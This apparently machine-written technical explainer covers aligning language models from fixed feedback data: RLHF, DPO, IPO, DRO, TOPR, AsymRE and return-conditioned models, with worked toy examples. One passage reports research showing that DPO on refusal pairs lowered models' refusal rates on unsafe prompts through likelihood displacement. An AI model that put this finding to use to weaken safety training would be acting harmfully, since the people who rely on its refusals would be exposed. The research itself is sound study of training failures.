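# Aligning language models from fixed feedback data: offline reinforcement learning and return-conditioned models

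## What does it mean to align a language model from fixed feedback data?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches it to continue text plausibly. A plausible reply to a question can still be false, rude or useless, so developers add a stage of alignment training, which uses judgements of the model's responses to change how probable those responses are. The judgements may come from people, another model, or a program that checks answers.

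The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on good demonstrations. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This last stage is called online training because the language model generates new responses throughout it, and each round of responses is scored by the reward model and used to update the language model's weights before the next round.

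Offline training uses logged data, a fixed set of prompts, responses and judgements collected beforehand, and the language model generates nothing new while it trains. The idea is older than its use on language models. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where trying out an unqualified policy is risky or expensive, so learning from records is the natural choice. The reasons for using it on language models are usually more mundane. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to avoid the unstable tuning and complicated distributed software that online training required.

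### One action or many

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action. A language model fits this description in two ways. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning for language models more stable, defines both.

In the response-level view, the whole response is a single action. The policy $\pi$ receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the response receives a reward $r(x,y)$, and the episode ends. This one-step problem is a contextual bandit.

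In the token-level view, every token is an action. The state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Nothing in the step is random. A robot that pushes a cup cannot be sure where the cup will stop, but a model that outputs the word "cup" has, with certainty, a text that now ends in "cup". *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual convention for rewards: zero at every token except the one that ends the response, which brings the reward for the whole. The two views assign the same probability to any response, because

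$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The response-level and token-level views differ in how they assign credit. Suppose a 300-token answer earns a reward of 2. In the response-level view, that score is all there is to learn, but in the token-level view we would also want to know which of the 300 choices deserve the reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *From r to Q* that ordinary RLHF mixes the two views, because it fits the reward as if a response were one action, then estimates values and updates the policy token by token. The distinction matters for offline methods too, since some need only a score for each complete response, while others depend on estimates for partial ones. In the token-level view, the next state is certain only until the response ends, after which it depends on the user's reply.

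### From preference pairs to a reward

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent answer themselves, so the typical record of human feedback is a preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a mark on the better one. To turn such marks into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has some hidden reward and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two rewards as follows:

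$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss. An advantage of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of 3 gives it about 95%.

The Bradley-Terry model thus predicts some disagreement between annotators. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, collected agreement rates of 68% and 72% from two early RLHF projects. The model treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared reward, so if two groups of annotators really want different things, it averages their preferences.

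A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Given a set of pairs in which $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, its parameters $\phi$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the reward model ranks it correctly by a margin of 1, and about 1.31 if the model ranks it incorrectly by the same margin. Incorrectly ranked pairs therefore influence training the most.

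This formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. As a result, preference pairs can show that a response is better than another answer to the same prompt, but not whether it is good in absolute terms. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged under the training objective below. The shift may not be harmless for a method that compares raw scores across prompts, for instance by applying one threshold to all of them.

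### The objective and its optimum

The simplest goal would be to maximise expected reward, but Korbak and colleagues explain that the best policy under this goal puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward prevents this. They concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output, but a model that has collapsed in this way can no longer represent uncertainty.

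The standard remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before alignment training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the average over the new policy's own responses of the log-ratio between new and old probabilities. The objective for a prompt $x$ is then

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

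The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on movement relative to the reward. The penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Far from that text, the measured reward can rise while true quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one expectation, divide by $-\beta$ so that the maximum becomes a minimum, and write $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$. The task is now to minimise

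$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. It sums instead to some number $Z(x)$, so divide by that number and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

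The expression to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is obtained by multiplying each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

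As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 3.43$, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the fifth. Mean reward rises from 0.75 under the reference model to about 1.76. D has the highest reward, but C becomes the most likely response because D is so rare under the reference model. A policy that always answered D would get a reward of 3 and a KL penalty of $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.00$, so its objective value would be close to zero. The reference model scores 0.75 on the same objective, and the optimum scores about 1.23. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 weakens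 the KL penalty, which raises D's optimal probability to about 0.65 and the mean reward to about 2.55.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They then asked whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for this problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same form for rewards that come from checking correctness, as in mathematics, where only the source of $r$ differs. The Bayesian reading matters here mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. The formula for $\pi^*$ does not specify where the training text should come from, so a developer may try to approximate $\pi^*$ with fresh samples or with old ones.

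Some approximation is unavoidable because the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The formula also implies that, for any $\beta$, a response with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward.

### PPO and GRPO

Offline methods are usually compared with two online algorithms. The older is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developed at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). It alternates between sampling from the current policy and taking several optimisation steps on those samples. A learned value function predicts the reward to expect from each state, and an action's advantage is how much more reward it earns than predicted. PPO raises the probability of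 actions with positive advantage and lowers the rest, but clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has moved by more than about 20% in the favourable direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. For language models, trainers apply the KL penalty at each token and add the reward at the last one. A full PPO run involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

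Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use the value function. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this leaves one fewer set of model weights in memory. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the toy model above produced A, A, B and C, the rewards would be 0, 0, 1 and 2, the mean 0.75, and the advantages roughly −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal. GRPO keeps clipping and the KL term, as the objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows. Later work found that the original loss could favour longer responses, and *OR Else* (2026) describes a corrected version,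 Dr. GRPO, that uses fewer tokens.

### Old labels, new text

In most online RLHF runs, no human annotators label new responses during training. The name suggests that they do, and this misunderstanding makes comparisons with offline methods hard to interpret. Responses and human labels can each be old or new, and three combinations occur in practice.

Training is offline when both the responses and their labels are fixed. For example, in a sentiment experiment, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues took 25,000 openings of film reviews, had a fine-tuned GPT-2 model write four continuations of each, and formed all six pairs per opening, for a total of 150,000 pairs. A sentiment classifier judged the pairs in place of a human. The behaviour policy, meaning whatever produced the logged responses, was also the reference model in this experiment. In other datasets, the behaviour policy is often something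 else, such as human writers or another company's chatbot. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own reference model on the preferred responses, so that it at least resembles the source of the data.

Ordinary online training combines fixed human labels with new responses. People label pairs of responses once, a reward model learns from those labels, and it can then score any amount of new text. An online run may therefore start from the same human data as an offline one. In the sentiment experiment, the same preference pairs trained both PPO's reward model and the offline method. Hu and colleagues did something similar with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on two public preference datasets and used it to score about 100,000 existing responses for their offline methods. For PPO they kept only the prompts,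 and the policy wrote new responses for the same reward model to score. If PPO wins a comparison like this, extra human feedback can't be the reason, because the reward model extrapolated the scores for the new responses from the existing labels.

Training on checkable tasks works much the same way, but without a reward model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a fixed set of stored answers. The model generated new solutions during training, and a program compared each one with the stored answer.

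When people label new responses from the current policy, they add information that reusing old labels cannot supply. Much of the theory of learning from comparisons assumes this setting, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note, whereas work on language models has typically learned from a fixed batch. Success with new human labels is evidence for collecting more of them, but it does not by itself show that generating new text for an old reward model would have helped.

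Training can also fall between offline and online. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with a number $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that generates the responses. Online training has $s = 1$, offline training has $s = \infty$, and values such as 10 or 100 give semi-online training. They used the same pairwise loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in all of these settings. Whether training is offline therefore depends on where the responses come from, not on the loss.

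The toy case shows what a fixed log can lack. Draw ten responses from the reference model and store them. The chance that D, the best response, is not among them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An online run that goes on sampling will probably meet D before long, and after 50 draws the chance of having missed it is down to about 8%. A trainer with only the ten stored responses has to hope that the model generalises to D from the others, which is the problem of coverage. Offline methods differ mainly in what they do with the responses that did make it into the log:

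- Filtering discards the logged responses that score below some threshold and trains the model to imitate the remainder.
- Weighting keeps every logged response and makes the model imitate the high-reward ones more strongly.
- Pairwise losses, such as DPO, widen the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response of each pair, measured against the reference model.
- Return-conditioned models, including the decision transformer, learn to produce text given the reward it earned, and at the time of use receive a high reward as their instruction.
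- Value-function methods estimate from the logs how much reward a partial response is likely to earn, and use those estimates to steer the choice of the next token.

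## How do filtering, weighting and pairwise losses learn from logged responses?

### Filtering and weighting

Filtering is the simplest of these methods. It applies the usual likelihood loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, only to logged responses whose reward exceeds a threshold $t$. Hu and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and set $t = 0$, so their model imitated the responses with above-average rewards.

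If the reference model generated the logged responses, and there are enough of them, filtering produces the reference model restricted to responses above the threshold. Of all the policies that only generate responses above the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. However, filtering gives a response that barely passed the same weight as the best one.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each response's likelihood loss by the exponential of its reward:

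$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy. To find the minimum, write the expectation as a sum, so that each $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ has the factor $\mu(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ in front of it. Dividing these factors by their total gives a probability distribution $q$, and the loss becomes a constant times the cross-entropy between $q$ and $\pi$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, so the trained policy is

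$$q(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is exactly $\pi^*$, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, when the reference model is the behaviour policy. The formula still holds for responses from another source, but the policy then stays close to that source instead of the reference model.

Real logs are finite, so they can miss some possible responses. For the toy prompt with four possible responses, suppose ten draws from the reference model gave five A, three B, two C and no D. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1 for each A, $e \approx 2.72$ for each B and $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for each C.

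| | Share of the log | After filtering (reward above 0) | After weighting | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| D (reward 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Mean reward | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| Mean reward minus KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.23 |

Filtering gets slightly more reward than weighting here, but it moves the model so far from the reference model that its objective value falls below the reference model's 0.75. Neither loss trains the model to give D any probability, because both only redistribute probability among logged responses.

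The choice of $\beta$ matters a good deal. Hu and colleagues used $\beta = 5$ on rewards that mostly lay between −2.5 and 2.5, which gives weights between about 0.61 and 1.65. Good responses therefore counted less than three times as much as bad ones in training, which may partly explain why weighting came last in their comparison. A very small $\beta$ is a problem too, because a handful of top-scoring responses then provide nearly all of the training signal.

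Weighting also depends on the constant offset in each prompt's rewards, which preference data do not determine. With $\beta = 5$, adding 10 to every reward for one prompt multiplies that prompt's influence on the shared network by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes the problem if the log has several responses per prompt.

Neither filtering nor weighting directly lowers the probability of a bad response. Filtering gives it no weight and weighting gives it a small positive weight, so its probability falls only because the probability of other responses rises. This makes both methods very stable, but it also discards whatever the model could have learned from the bad responses.

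### Direct preference optimisation

Pairwise losses do push down. DPO starts from the same optimum, $\pi^*$, and runs the formula backwards, in steps that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out. Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term is hopeless to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives a margin $m$ for each preference pair and a loss to minimise:

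$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big].$$

This is the reward model's loss from before, with the policy's log-ratios in place of a separate network's scores. In the toy case, the probability of C rises from 0.15 to 0.323 at the optimum, a log-ratio of 0.77, and the probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.146, a log-ratio of −1.23. The log-ratios differ by 2, which equals the difference between the two responses' rewards.

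Each training step raises $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ with equal weight, proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and drops to about 0.05 when the margin $m$ reaches 3. Pairs with a large positive margin therefore have little further effect on the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, matched or beat PPO-based RLHF. They did not establish how well it generalises beyond the logged data compared with an explicit reward model, or whether a slight late decline in performance in one experiment was over-optimisation. The derivation doesn't answer either question, because it shows only that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is enough data. Later work found that DPO can raise the probability of poor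 responses that are absent from the log.

The logistic loss can overfit pairs that carry a single label, as most do. If C beat A the only time anyone compared them, $-\log \sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the best fit is an infinite margin, with A's probability at zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the common notation of *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the IPO loss is $(m-1)^2$, which is zero at a margin of 1 and rises on either side, so the gap between the two log-ratios settles at $1/\beta$.

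The difference is clearer when many annotators label the same pair. If 73% prefer C to A, DPO's best margin is 1, the reward difference that Bradley-Terry infers, while IPO's is $2 \times 0.73 - 1 = 0.46$. As agreement approaches 100%, DPO's best margin goes to infinity and IPO's approaches 1. SLiC, another pairwise method, uses the loss $\max(0, 1-m)$, which raises the margin to 1 but does not reduce a larger one.

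### Learning from single scored responses

People using a chatbot rarely compare two answers, but they often leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one. Richemond and colleagues designed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for this kind of record. With only one response per prompt there is no second reward to cancel $\beta \log Z(x)$, so DRO learns that term with a separate network, $V(x)$. At the optimum, $r(x,y) - V(x)$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio for every response, and the loss penalises any difference between them:

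$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

In the toy case, the correct $V$ is $\log 3.43 \approx 1.23$. Response A has reward 0, so its target log-ratio is −1.23, and its probability should fall from 0.50 to 0.146 and no further. A bad response therefore has a specific target probability, which DPO's loss does not provide.

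Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique optimum if the behaviour policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. The toy log breaks this condition because it has no D, so the squared loss alone does not determine the policy. Every $V$ from 0.89 upwards fits A, B and C perfectly, and D receives the remaining probability, which is zero at 0.89, 29% at the correct 1.23 and 67% at 2.

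Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses. KTO also learns from single responses but uses no learned value for each prompt. A PaLM 2 judge preferred DRO's outputs in 63.4% of comparisons when both methods trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model, and in 57.5% when they trained a 3-billion-parameter one. KTO's penalty strength was chosen from three settings, while DRO used its default. DRO did much better with separate networks for the policy and the value. In shorter runs, it beat the fine-tuned starting model 76.6% of the time with separate networks and 55.5% with a shared one. The tests covered only small models and one dataset, and did not include DPO. The developers of the Kimi models later derived a similar loss from the same optimum. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025)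 describes that loss as a policy-gradient loss plus a squared penalty.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. If training divides the preferred response's probability by ten and the rejected one's by a hundred, the gap widens and the loss falls. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the loss does not determine which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign when the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

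Earlier researchers attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity or interference between many training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that neither is necessary by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" in response to a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

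The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step on one pair moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In an invented two-dimensional example, the preferred token "No" has the vector $(-2, 1)$, the rejected token "Never" has $(-3, 0)$, and "Yes" has $(2, 1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1, 1)$. Adding it to the text vector changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both, because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

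For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this kind of similarity with a score called CHES. To compute it, they sum the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, and training on higher-scoring groups always lowered the probability of the preferred responses more. The number of edits separating two responses did not show this pattern with displacement.

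Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when the training pairs favor refusals. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts, ranked refusals above compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs. In more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly contrasted one refusal with another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Each model had written its responses just before training, so the drop wasn't due to old data or another model's data.

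Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred response stopped the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to about 15% worked too, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Human-labelled responses from a varied set of models formed more sharply contrasting pairs and caused no displacement. Switching to IPO does not prevent displacement, because IPO also depends only on the gap. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. The risk is highest when both responses in a pair are of the same kind.

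### Policy gradients on old responses

Another way to learn from failures is to treat the log as material for ordinary reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, samples a response from the current policy and changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - V\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The update makes a response more likely if it scores above the baseline $V$ and less likely if it scores below. GRPO's group mean is one such baseline. When responses are sampled from the current policy, the baseline affects only how noisy the updates are. Logged responses are off-policy, meaning they come from a different policy, so the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

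The textbook correction multiplies each response's update by its importance weight, $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. This gives more weight to responses that the current policy produces more often than the behaviour policy did, and it makes the average update correct. However, $w$ is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the current policy gives each token of a 300-token response just 5% more probability than the behaviour policy did, the weight is $1.05^{300}$, or about 2.3 million. With 5% less at each token, it is about 0.0000002. Even if each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1, 1,000 logged responses of this length are roughly as informative as 50 sampled from the current policy.

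Leaving the weights out is worse if some rewards are negative. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the loss for a bad response keeps improving as its log-probability goes to minus infinity. This hardly matters in online training, because the model stops sampling a response once it becomes unlikely. In a fixed log, the response appears as often as before, and training keeps pushing its probability down just as strongly until the model's output degenerates. PPO's clipping prevents this, but it also removes the gradient from most responses once the policy has moved, so learning stalls.

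In TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues' method, a response with positive reward keeps a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, while a response with negative reward gets its importance weight, capped at 1. If the behaviour policy gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.05, its weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Training therefore pushes the answer's probability down less strongly as the answer becomes less likely.

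| Method | Weight on a good response | Weight on a bad response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | Stable, learns nothing from failures |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 | Fast at first, then collapses |
| Importance sampling | $w$ | $w$ | Correct on average, very noisy |
| Truncated importance sampling | $w$, at most 1 | $w$, at most 1 | Less noisy, slow on good but unlikely responses |
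| TOPR | 1 | $w$, at most 1 | Fast on good responses, stable on bad ones |

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and each solution received +1 if it was right or −1 if it was wrong. The researchers then trained the model on these solutions once, with no KL penalty. REINFORCE without correction eventually produced mostly invalid output, and PPO barely improved. DPO did well but fell clearly short of TOPR, as did training on the correct solutions alone. On the harder MATH benchmark, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's accuracy. The researchers also used TOPR to train an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions. Training on 480,000 examples raised its accuracy at this task from 32.6% to 70.9%.

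The case for putting a ceiling on the weight of bad responses is weaker than the case for using them at all. In the default set-up, plain importance sampling performed as well as TOPR. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this partly to a standard limit on the size of each parameter update and partly to the data, only about a third of which were wrong answers. When they loosened the limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, plain importance sampling increased the rate of bad reasoning from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the base model. The ceiling thus seems to help more by preventing damage in difficult settings than by raising peak accuracy.

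### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, dropped importance weights and changed only the baseline. They argue that a model can learn little from another policy's mistakes, which it might never have made. So their method, AsymRE, sets the baseline a little below the behaviour policy's mean reward, which strengthens updates towards good responses and weakens updates away from bad ones.

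They also derive the policy that training converges to if each response has its own freely adjustable probability. For the toy prompt, with unlimited logged data from the reference model and that model's mean reward of 0.75, their formula gives the following.

| Baseline | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
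| 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

The mean reward rises with the baseline, but at 0.75 the policy suddenly produces only C. If a developer collects new responses from this policy, every one will be C, so further training on them cannot recover D. With the baseline at 0.5, three rounds of collecting responses and retraining would raise D's share from 17% to 57%. Arnal and colleagues prove in general that when the baseline is below the behaviour policy's mean reward, the trained policy is always at least as good as the behaviour policy and keeps some variety. Both guarantees fail when the baseline is at or above that mean.

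Language models behaved much as the theory predicts. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, again with rewards of +1 and −1. Every 250 steps they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses, which makes the training semi-online. All seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed, while runs with the baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO here and ended up more accurate, though Arnal and colleagues want further tests before drawing firm conclusions. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports one such test, with mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored nine points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on all three sets drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

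Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ helps because it adds $\delta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ to the objective for every logged response, good or bad, which is ordinary imitation of the log. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this extra imitation stops the policy from drifting to responses whose reward it overestimates. The resulting guarantee requires the log to cover one good policy, not every policy the model could represent. Once the baseline is below the lowest reward, every response has a positive weight, so the method is again a form of weighting.

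TOPR and AsymRE seem to give opposite advice about the baseline. With rewards of +1 and −1, a share $p$ of correct answers and a baseline $c$, Le Roux and colleagues calculate the effective share of positive examples as

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1-c)}{1 + (1-2p)c}.$$

They found that TOPR worked best with this share at 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the logged answers were correct. Setting $c$ to the mean reward, $2p-1$, always gives an effective share of 50%. AsymRE must stay above 50% to avoid collapse, so it has to give successes more weight than failures, while TOPR works best with failures weighted much more heavily. TOPR's taper probably explains the difference, because it weakens the push against a bad response once the model has learned to avoid it. No experiment has yet isolated the taper's effect, and the training data also differed, since AsymRE's model generated new responses during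 training while TOPR's main tests used a fixed log.

The choice between them may depend on what the log contains. TOPR needs the behaviour policy's probability for each response, which datasets written by people or closed chatbots do not include. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a problem that can arise without those probabilities. Positive and negative advantages may sum to zero across a group, but each one multiplies the response's current log-probability, so responses with low probability under the model can dominate the loss. AsymRE does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities, but it needs an estimate of the mean reward for each prompt, and therefore several scored responses per prompt. A log with a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating per prompt has neither the probabilities nor the repeated responses, which leaves filtering, weighting or a learned value such as DRO's.

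## How does a decision transformer become an alignment method?

A log with one score per response can also train a return-conditioned model, which learns to imitate every response, good or bad, with its score as an extra input. The decision transformer, the best-known model of this kind, originally played video games and controlled simulated robots.

### Rewards as inputs

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually predict how much reward an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the reverse, a network that takes a reward as input and outputs the actions that led to it. The input is a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time", and the training examples come from past experience. If an agent scored 5 points between steps 10 and 30, its action at step 10 is a valid example of how to get 5 points in 20 steps, even if a better agent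 would have scored 50. Every pair of time steps gives another example, so one run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million.

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a tiny environment. In the start state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only available action loses 1 point. The other action earns 1 point and ends the episode. An agent told to get 2 points in one step should take the first action, and an agent told to get 1 point in one step should take the second. To get 1 point in two steps, it should take the first action, because 2 − 1 = 1. In an environment this small, counting past episodes is enough to fill in the whole table of commands and actions. In larger environments, a neural network replaces the counts, and it may generalise to commands that no past episode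 matches.

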